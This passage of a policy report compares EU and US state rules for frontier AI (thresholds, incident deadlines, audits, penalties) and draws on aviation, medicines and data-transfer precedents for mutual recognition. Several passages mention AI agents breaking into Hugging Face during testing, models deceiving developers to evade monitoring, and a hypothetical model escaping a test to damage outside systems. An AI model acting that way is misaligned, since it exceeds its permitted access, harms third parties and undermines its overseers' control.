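The accord of September 2026 has no legal force (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). No regulator can fine a signatory for missing the agreed date to hire auditors or set internal standards.

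### The duties side by side

The three state laws share a template. Much of the wording of California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reappears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text cited here is the engrossed bill, which predates the version the governor signed in July 2026, so details of the final law may differ.

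| Duty | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | US federal: June order and accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027, in part 2028 | Voluntary |
| **Who is covered** | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission; no revenue test | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As California | As California | Companies that take part |
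| **Safety framework** | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| **Evaluation** | State-of-the-art tests; full results to the AI Office | Published summary of risk assessments | As California | As California | Government access before release |
| **Outside audit** | No yearly audit; outside evaluators, or a reason for having none | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |
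| **Security of weights** | Protection against specified kinds of attacker | Framework describes the developer's practices | As California | As California | No duty |
| **Incident reports** | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | No duty |
| **Whistleblowers** | General EU directive; Code encourages protection | Legal protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the act | Internal reporting duties | No duty |
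| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | None |

### Who has to comply

The states define a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York adopted both figures when it amended its law, and they match California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

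Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must still report critical incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without facing the $1 million fine.

The EU has no revenue test, though the Code lets small companies file less detailed reports. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add other criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably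 pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Developers have strict duties in the EU for any model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but none for that model under the US state laws.

### One document with two uses

All four binding laws lead a large developer to write a safety framework, but they give regulators different powers over it. California's SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, reduces the risk and protects unreleased weights. The law does not specify how cautious the framework must be. New York's wording is slightly firmer, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten matters, rather than how it "approaches" them.

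Under the Code, a developer defines tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, and explains why it considers the risk acceptable at each tier. It must leave a safety margin for capabilities that its tests missed. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

Suppose a company will hold back a model only if the model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. That standard is lax, because a model could do a lot of damage by helping a trained biologist with the two hardest steps. In California, the company complies if it publishes the standard and follows it, but in the EU, the AI Office can object that the standard leaves an unacceptable risk and that the company has therefore breached Article 55.

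The rules on evaluation differ in a similar way. Before a model goes on sale, a signatory of the Code sends the AI Office a report with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It can file most of the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report every six months. State law requires only that a large developer publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases the model. California's law gives the public a firmer right to information than the Code does, but the EU regulator receives far more information.

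The AI Office receives these reports without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws" that apply to the developer. American security law could therefore keep parts of an American company's test results from the European regulator, and those might well be the parts on weapons.

### Auditors, thieves and employees

The Code relies mainly on outside evaluators, who test models, rather than outside auditors, who check whether a company has followed its rules. Once a model is on the market, the developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to its written-out reasoning where it exists. The developer normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. A developer that used no outside evaluator before release must justify this to the AI Office. CSIS notes that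 the Act itself does not require outside evaluation, which is controversial in Europe too.

Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, regard as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Legislators in both those states had considered compulsory outside checks and dropped them. The engrossed bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit would catch a company that ignores its own framework, but the company with the lax pathogen standard could pass, because the auditor checks compliance and the standard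 breaks no rule.

The Code is also more specific than the state laws about security. A signatory must say which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and choose protections that can stop them. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The state laws require a developer to describe its security practices and follow them as described.

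California protects whistleblowers more than the Code does. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the employee who made the report each month what they have done about it. Employees without responsibility for these risks, such as an engineer on another team who notices a problem, have to rely on California's general labour law.

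The Code mentions non-retaliation only as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture, so European employees depend mostly on the EU's general whistleblower directive. The chairs thought this was not enough and asked for a dedicated channel, which the AI Office opened in November 2025. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting as one of the Illinois law's distinguishing features.

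### Agreement on how, disagreement on what

CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks as they stood in June 2026, including the Code and all three state laws. It found that nearly all call for developers of frontier models to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the model's risks. They differ on which companies, models and risks they cover, and on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

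A comparison of the duties confirms the disagreement. The compute thresholds differ tenfold, and the rules cover different harms. The state laws apply only to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. These incidents must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

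The laws agree on the names of the duties but less on their substance. A framework that a regulator can reject is a different safeguard from one that a company only has to follow. The laws also differ on audits and deadlines, which both concern how to govern. Among the three American states, the pattern is the reverse of the one CSIS describes. Their definitions of what to govern are nearly identical, and they differ mostly in how to govern it.

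The requirements also overlap because legislators mostly wrote down what the leading companies already did, as California's legislature acknowledges in the opening findings of SB 53. More demanding bills failed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, a stricter version of the same law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The measures that all these laws share are therefore the ones that companies would tolerate. They are a practical basis for an agreement, but the companies' tolerance is weak evidence that the measures are enough.

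### What the Commission can do, and has done

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that violates its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains. Refusing to answer the Commission, or misleading it, can lead to the same fine. The 7% ceiling that American critics cite applies to AI practices that the Act bans.

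For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If the developer expects to gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard, the European fine outweighs the gain once the chance of paying it in full exceeds about 8%. A single Californian fine would not outweigh the gain even if the developer were certain to pay it. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity may cost more than either fine, but SB 53 deters large companies mainly through disclosure.

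So far, the Commission appears to have used only the mildest of its powers, by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. It does not seem to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market. Asking questions is a sensible first step for an office that can't yet check much of what companies declare, and the answers may show whether the two companies have been counting the same kinds of incident. The office needs staff to check those answers. The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone, with pay high enough to compete for leading researchers, as it is at the British institute.

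The United States has little that compares with the EU's AI Office. In California, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and the state's first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. New York will have a closer equivalent, a unit in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and recovers its costs from large developers.

### A stolen model

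Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million has signed the Code and sells a model in Europe and the United States. The model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three state laws will be in effect, the company finds that intruders have copied the model's weights, though nobody has been hurt.

Under the Code, the theft of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company has five days, until Saturday 6 March, to report it to the AI Office. It does not have to tell California, New York or Illinois, because their laws treat a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

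At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March, the company learns that someone has used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and that a patient has died as a result. It now has to meet these deadlines:

- **Police or another suitable authority:** 24 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 March, if the incident still puts lives in imminent danger. All three state laws have this rule, Illinois' at least in the engrossed bill.
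- **EU AI Office:** two days, until Friday 12 March, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Otherwise it has ten days because of the death, until Saturday 20 March.
- **New York's financial services department:** 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Saturday 13 March.
- **Illinois' emergency management agency and attorney general:** also 72 hours. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms this deadline for the signed law.
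- **California's Office of Emergency Services:** 15 days, until Thursday 25 March.

If the same thing had happened in December 2026, only the European and Californian deadlines would have applied. In Europe, the Act would have required a developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, to report it "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days.

The deadlines also run from different moments. In New York and Illinois, the clock starts when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, it starts when the company discovers the incident, and under the Code, when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. A company that takes a week to trace the attack to its own model could meet the Code's deadline but, depending on what it suspected earlier, miss New York's.

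US state law is sometimes stricter than the EU's rules. All three states count it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. They make an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The Code sets reporting deadlines only for breaches and harm, so none applies to deception alone.

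### Incidents before release

The largest gap in the European rules is for models not yet on sale. According to a summary of his article on the news site PYMNTS, Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, reads the Act as generally excluding internal research models and pre-release testing, so an accident in a controlled test may not be covered. Article 2 of the Act supports this reading because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents were in such a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

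The Code, by contrast, seems to cover development before release too. Its signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including "development that occurs before and after a model has been placed on the market". They promise to stop developing a model if its risks are unacceptable, and to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Several of their commitments also fall due before release, such as finishing the safety framework at least two weeks ahead.

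Both readings can be right about different models. If a company intends to sell a model in Europe, the Act's duties apply during development, because the company cannot assess the risks properly if it waits until the day of release. If only the company's own researchers ever use the model, the duties may never begin. The Code is a way to comply with the Act, so it can't easily extend the law to models that the Act leaves out. The Commission could still hold that an internal model is part of the development of a later product, and a court might agree.

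American state law is clearer about unreleased models. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a large enough model, whether or not it ever releases the model. Under SB 53, large developers must also send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York's act and the engrossed Illinois bill contain the same duty. The EU has no separate duty of this kind.

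But the states' definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of a test and does $10 million of damage to another company's computers, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone. California's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion, so the developer probably would not have to report the incident there. In Europe it would have five days to report it if the Code applies to the model, but possibly no deadline if the model was never meant for sale. The Commission could still ask the developer about the incident, as it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, but the developer could argue that it doesn't have to answer.

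## How the EU and US recognise each other's approvals for aircraft, medicines and data

On 17 June 2026, Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, "We test planes before flying them," CNA reported. She called the EU and the US world leaders in aviation safety and thought they could set an example in AI too. Two days earlier, in *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa at the G7* (von der Leyen, 2026), she had compared testing AI models before release with what governments already do for aeroplanes and medical devices. She asked for cooperation between the independent bodies that evaluate models.

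In aviation, one of von der Leyen's two examples, EU and US authorities rely heavily on each other's checks, under detailed procedures that they keep revising. For medical devices, her other example, the two sides agreed to mutual recognition in 1998 but never got it working. Her comparison also leaves out that airlines may not fly passengers in unapproved aircraft, whereas the American tests of AI models are voluntary, as she acknowledged in the same speech, according to To Manifesto, a Greek news site.

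### How a US aircraft gets its European certificate

The aviation safety agreement has been in force since 1 May 2011, according to European Sources Online (2018). It makes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responsible for aircraft approvals. Article 4, in the FAA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, obliges each side to accept the other's findings and approvals on the terms in the annexes. Neither side has to accept the other's standards unless an annex provides otherwise. This is the narrow kind of mutual recognition, as when an American laboratory tests the ladder at the European load in the stepladder example.

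The procedures for aircraft designs are in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. Their seventh revision took effect in November 2023, and an amendment followed in June 2025, as the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* records. For an American manufacturer, they work like this:

1. The manufacturer applies to the FAA and classifies its project as "basic" or "non-basic". The FAA checks the classification and prepares the file for EASA.
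2. If the project is a minor design change, or a basic one that needs no new certificate, EASA accepts the FAA's approval without an application or a review. The FAA has already checked the change against both American and European requirements.
3. If a basic change does need a new certificate, EASA issues one without examining the design.
4. If the project is non-basic, EASA examines it, using agreed criteria to decide how deeply. A completely new aircraft always falls into this group. So does a major change that meets any of ten criteria, such as new technology, a novel use of existing technology, or a new method of showing compliance.
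5. EASA issues its own certificate. It can later audit a sample of the basic approvals on paper, but the results cannot reopen a certificate unless they reveal an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

Even after fifteen years under this agreement, an airliner certified in the United States still needs a European certificate, but the agreement removes most of the work that certificate would otherwise require. The two sides go further for repairs, where each accepts the other's approved designs without checking them against its own requirements.

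The agencies can also check on each other. Each may take part in the other's internal quality audits, ask for information about accidents, and get help gaining access to companies on the other side. Each can still set its own level of safety and act immediately against a danger, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. If they disagree about a set of findings and talks fail, either can stop accepting those findings on 30 days' notice. Ending the whole agreement requires 60 days' notice.

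The agreement replaced arrangements between the United States and individual European countries, the oldest of which was made with Spain in 1957. Its annexes may cover a subject only if the two sides agree that their standards and practices are "sufficiently compatible".

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was the hardest test of these procedures. It was a modified version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and in June 2012 Boeing applied to both authorities to amend the existing certificate. EASA's engineers focused on the main new features brought to their attention, including the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. Both authorities approved the aircraft in March 2017.

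One new feature was MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as new or critical. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

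EASA banned the Boeing 737 Max from European airspace on 12 March 2019. According to City AM's *Boeing 737 Max*, its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that EASA had four conditions for lifting the ban. EASA would certify Boeing's changes itself instead of delegating to the FAA, and it would carry out its own broader design review. Investigators also had to understand the accidents sufficiently, and crews had to be adequately trained. In AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), Ky insisted that such a failure would not happen under Europe's more structured system of delegation. But EASA had approved the same aircraft, and an agency that has relied on a mistaken finding has an obvious reason to check for itself.

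Aviation Today (2021) reported that the review took more than 20 months and, according to Ky, "started from scratch". EASA flew its own tests and found problems well beyond MCAS. A failure in one bundle of wires could also have moved the tail surface that pushes the nose down, a risk the original certification should have eliminated. Pilots in a simulator found that the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much to do. EASA also prohibited a type of high-precision approach because its tests did not fully show that the approach was safe after a sensor failure.

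These findings are good evidence for a second examination, although this one was not wholly independent. For one failure, EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. The second examination also meant a longer wait for approval in Europe. The FAA's approval was published on 20 November 2020, according to EASA, and the European one followed on 27 January 2021.

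That month Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had been getting less involved in projects approved by the FAA, but had now stopped this trend. The National reported that closer scrutiny would also apply to Canadian and Brazilian aircraft. But Ky had said in 2019 that EASA's staff of 800 could not examine every manufacturer's software analysis in detail, only whatever was critical to safety.

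The written procedures have changed less than his speech suggests. The sixth revision, agreed before the crashes, let each agency accept more of the other's approvals without technical involvement, as Aviation Today (2017) explained. According to EASA's *FAQ n.44038*, it took effect in March 2018. The MAX had been approved a year earlier, so the revision cannot have caused the failure. EASA may well examine American designs more closely now, but the seventh revision, written after the crashes, still aims to reduce the second authority's involvement and requires each agency to record the hours it spends.

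### Six sectors in one agreement

The EU and the US tried to recognise each other's conformity assessments in six sectors under the Mutual Recognition Agreement, which they signed in May 1998 and brought into force that December. Each sector had its own annex.

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Came into operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Came into operation |
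| Recreational boats | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | Stalled |
| Medical devices | Stalled |
| Manufacturing practice for medicines | Stalled, then replaced in 2017 |

Mutual recognition was easier in telecommunications because the US communications regulator had decided to let private bodies certify equipment, and it could treat European bodies much as it treated American ones. A wrongly certified telephone also does limited harm.

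Mutual recognition of electrical safety approvals stalled because the US and Europe required proof from different parties. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many electrical products used at work to be certified by a laboratory that OSHA has recognised. In Europe, manufacturers can declare for themselves that most such products comply. American exporters could therefore sell there without a laboratory or an agreement, while an agreement would have required OSHA to trust laboratories vetted by other governments. OSHA kept its own procedure for recognising laboratories, and in 2010 it also turned down a European request to accept manufacturers' declarations.

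For medical devices, the difficulty was that the two sides used different kinds of assessors. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, decides whether the riskier devices may go on sale. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies do most of this work, and the manufacturers pay them. The annex provided for three years of joint exercises to build each side's confidence in the other's assessors. The two sides never finished these exercises, and the FDA went on making its own decisions.

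A separate agreement on ships' equipment, in force since 2004, achieved more than any of the six annexes. Each side accepts listed products that the other has approved under the other's own rules. This was possible because both sets of rules implement the same international conventions, which left the legislatures almost nothing to disagree about.

### Rebuilding the medicines annex

The medicines annex covered factory inspections, which check that a factory keeps its equipment clean, records what goes into each batch and tests the result. Without the annex, a factory supplying both markets could expect inspections from both sides. Under the annex, each side would still decide for itself which medicines to approve. The annex was due to start after three years of assessment, but that period ended in 2001 without it coming into operation.

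One reason was that the Europeans had only one American inspectorate to assess, the FDA, while the FDA had to assess one in every EU country, because national authorities carry out the inspections there. The EU also kept gaining members, which added to the FDA's work.

In 2012, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff observed the audits that European inspectorates already carried out on one another, instead of setting up a new system. For each country, they considered whether the inspectorate had the legal power to inspect, enough trained staff, rules against conflicts of interest, and the means to act against substandard factories. EU experts assessed the FDA in a similar way.

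The EU and US adopted a new annex in March 2017, and the European Commission confirmed in June that the FDA's inspections were equivalent. The FDA recognised the first eight European countries on 1 November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. The work took about five years from the first observed audits and 21 years from the signing of the original agreement.

The FDA's country-by-country approach made the annex usable because recognition could begin with eight inspectorates while the other twenty waited. An authority on either side can still refuse a particular inspection report if the report has gaps or if defective medicines have turned up, and can send its own inspectors.

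### Personal data and recognition by one side

Data protection differs because the EU decides alone. EU law restricts sending personal data abroad, but if the Commission finds another country's protection "adequate", companies can send data there without further safeguards. This is equivalence rather than mutual recognition, although the United States has had to change its practices to obtain a favourable decision.

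The first decision, in 2000, approved the Safe Harbour scheme. American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against those that broke the promise. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision in October 2015. It held that adequate protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, and that the Commission had not shown that American protection met this standard. It also held that the decision had wrongly limited the power of national data protection authorities to investigate complaints like Schrems's.

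A replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted four years. The Court annulled it in July 2020 because US law allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it. The scheme had an ombudsperson for complaints, but the Court was not convinced that this official was independent or could bind the intelligence agencies. The judgment took effect at once, and many companies used standard contracts instead.

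President Biden then signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and set up a court to review complaints. On that basis, the Commission adopted its adequacy decision for the present EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who appealed to the Court of Justice. The General Court judged the framework on the facts of July 2023, so its ruling does not settle the effect of later changes in the US. The adequacy decision is binding unless the Commission repeals it or the Court of Justice annuls it.

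The framework is vulnerable because a later president can revoke the executive order it relies on. An equivalence decision for AI that relied on President Trump's June order or the White House accord would be equally vulnerable. It would also have to survive a challenge in the same court, and two annulments suggest that the judges will not lower the standard just because the Commission wants a deal.

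### Scoring frontier AI on five conditions

Five conditions explain most of these successes and failures. They are drawn from only a few cases, so they are more useful for finding weak points in a proposal than for predicting whether it will succeed.

| Condition | Where it was present | Where its absence did harm | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable rules | Ships' equipment, medicine factories | Electrical safety, personal data | Partly met |
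| A competent authority on each side | Aircraft, medicine factories | Medical devices | Partly met in the EU, not met in the US |
| A stable object to certify | Aircraft designs, medicine factories | The modified 737 | Not met for models, partly met for developers |
| Access to the evidence | Observed audits of inspectorates | The first review of the 737 MAX | Partly met |
| A right to withdraw trust | The grounding of the 737 MAX | Limits on data authorities under Safe Harbour | Met in law, weaker in practice |

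EU and US rules for frontier AI are only partly alike. Both sides expect a safety framework, but an American finding that a company follows its own framework does not show that the framework is strict enough for the AI Act. In aviation, the FAA deals with such differences by checking many designs against European requirements too. This works when a requirement is precise enough for a foreign engineer to apply. But whether a systemic risk is "acceptable" is a matter of judgement, and an American assessor might judge it quite differently from the AI Office.

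CAISSI's lack of authority to approve models is a harder problem. An FAA certificate is a legal decision, and without it a manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft for normal use. CAISSI can test a model, but it cannot license one or keep it off the market, so it has no approval for Europe to recognise. The EU's AI Office has only part of this authority. It can order a dangerous model off the market, but a developer does not need its permission to release one. Von der Leyen's comparison with aircraft therefore describes a system that neither side has built for AI. Today they could exchange test results instead of approvals, and each regulator would weigh the results for itself as evidence.

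The Commission could start more modestly, as the FDA did when it recognised European inspectorates piecemeal. It could assess American authorities one at a time, perhaps beginning with New York's new unit for frontier AI. However, that unit has no record to assess yet, and the FDA and the Europeans took years to assess inspectorates that had been inspecting factories for decades.

AI models are also hard to certify because developers can change them after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools or altering the filters on their answers. If every update needed its own 30-day review, a model that changed monthly would always be under review. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by sorting changes into basic and non-basic, according to their importance. For an AI model, new wording in a refusal message could count as basic, and giving the model control of a computer as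 non-basic. But changes to a model are harder to sort, because a developer often cannot predict which abilities further training will alter, whereas an engineer can usually trace which parts of an aircraft a new component affects. The developer may have to test the updated model before it can classify the change.

The 737 MAX shows that sorting can fail even for machines that engineers understand well. Part of its approval carried over from earlier 737s, and a critical function received too little attention among the many changes. A developer could repeat this mistake, in good faith or not, by presenting a new model as a small update to an approved one.

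Regulators could follow the medicines annex and recognise each other's inspections of a developer's security, testing procedures and incident reporting, much as they do with drug factories. These change less often than the model, and inspectors can examine them on site. As with medicines, passing an inspection would not guarantee a safe product, so each side would still have to judge the model itself.

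The AI Office already receives developers' reports, except for anything withheld under US national security law. Under the aviation agreement, only the authorities' own employees may see trade secrets unless the owner consents. A similar clause could protect a developer's secrets, but it would not give European officials access to classified test results. Access to the model itself can also depend on the US government. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the EU was negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos for its cybersecurity agency when the US suspended the model in June. The usefulness of the evidence also depends on which questions were asked. EASA examined what others had marked as important, so a European regulator that relies on American tests should choose at least some of the questions itself.

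The right to withdraw trust is the easiest of the five to write into an agreement. The Commission could restrict a model in Europe whatever the American tests had found, just as EASA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019 although the FAA had certified it. Using that right is harder with open models, because no regulator can recall copies that people have already downloaded. It is also harder when European companies depend on the model. Airlines could fly older Boeings and Airbuses on some of the MAX's routes, but a company that has built its products on one American model may have no substitute ready, and the Commission would know that when deciding whether to act.

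## Legal routes to recognising the other side's safeguards

The European Union could begin to accept American safeguards without a treaty, because the AI Act gives developers some choice in how they prove compliance. American states have less flexibility because their laws provide for recognising federal rules but not foreign ones. OpenAI asked California to recognise the EU's Code of Practice, but the state did not.

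### Proving compliance outside the Code

A developer of general-purpose models can show compliance by signing the Code, following a harmonised standard, or persuading the Commission in some other way. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer that uses neither the Code nor a standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Paragraph 2 of *Article 55* repeats those words for the safety duties on models with systemic risk. Meta, which signed no part of the Code, has to use alternative means for all its duties, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright.

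Neither article prescribes a form for the evidence. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that developers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. A company could therefore send the AI Office the safety framework it published for California, with a table showing which of the Code's commitments each part meets. The AI Office assesses the evidence, but neither article sets a deadline for an answer or provides for a certificate. A company whose evidence falls short may learn this only when the office asks questions or opens a case.

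A file prepared for California can serve as evidence of compliance in the EU, because the phrase "alternative adequate means" does not exclude documents written for another government. The file is not enough on its own to show compliance, because the means must be adequate for the European duties. The company with the lax standard for pathogens would comply in California but could still breach Article 55. Article 53 also requires several things that California's SB 53 does not, including a copyright policy and information for firms that build on the model.

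The weakness of this route is that the Commission judges one company at a time. These paragraphs do not let it declare Californian law equivalent for all companies, the way it can declare another country's data protection adequate. But it could publish guidance on which Californian documents it will normally accept and how much of each duty they satisfy. That would be the quickest form of recognition open to the EU, and the Commission could change the guidance as soon as it lost confidence in the documents.

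Harmonised standards give a developer more certainty. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", but only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". In the stepladder example, the law might require only that a step be strong enough, while the standard sets the test load and how to apply it. If a manufacturer follows the standard, the authorities must assume that its ladder is strong enough unless they can show otherwise. An American developer can follow a European standard without any agreement between governments. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to exist yet. Until one does, developers can use the Code instead, but it doesn't give them the same presumption.

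Article 39 of the Act lets the EU authorise assessment bodies from a country with which it has an agreement to do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that check some products before sale. But the article belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, such as some systems that identify people by their faces. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which gives notified bodies no role and requires no certificate. An American assessment body could one day use Article 39 to certify a face-recognition system built on a frontier model, but not the model itself. Even that would first require an agreement between the EU and the United States that covers AI, which the one they signed in 1998 does not.

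### What OpenAI asked of California

On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", meaning the EU's Code of Practice (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A safety agreement with a federal agency would also count. OpenAI would have qualified on both grounds, because it had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with the federal testing centre.

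Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, and that duplicate rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. His best point was that a federal centre can use classified information and national security experts in testing, which a state can't easily match.

But the letter's test was whether a company had signed the Code, so a signatory could have neglected its commitments and remained compliant in California. The federal alternative was weaker still, because an agreement to let officials test a model need not oblige the developer to fix the problems they find, and it gives the public no safety framework to read.

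Seven weeks later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has no clause recognising the EU Code. The law does allow a federal rule to replace its own rule on incident reports. This resembles a small part of OpenAI's request, though the letter may not have influenced that clause. Recognition could be raised again, because the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year, taking account of international standards (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

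The idea went further in Illinois, where legislators introduced it in a bill, SB 3444. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have treated a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant if it agreed "to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56" of the EU's Act, the article on codes of practice. An agreement giving a federal agency access to its models would also have sufficed. A compliant developer would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 people, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Agreeing to the EU requirements could therefore have protected a negligent developer from lawsuits by victims in Illinois. PPC Land reported that OpenAI backed the bill.

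Besides the shield, the bill had a technical fault. The AI Act lets developers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard replaces it, so the Illinois law could have ended up referring to a text the EU no longer used. If the law had accepted whatever the EU adopted later, European officials could have changed the duties of companies in Illinois without a vote there. Any state that wants to recognise foreign rules must accept one of these problems or review each new version itself.

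Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits. OpenAI had changed its approach before the governor signed the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the matching laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

In August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. If California agreed, signing the EU Code would be a weaker substitute for following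 state law, because the AI Act may not cover models that a company doesn't intend to sell.

### Where the states defer to federal rules

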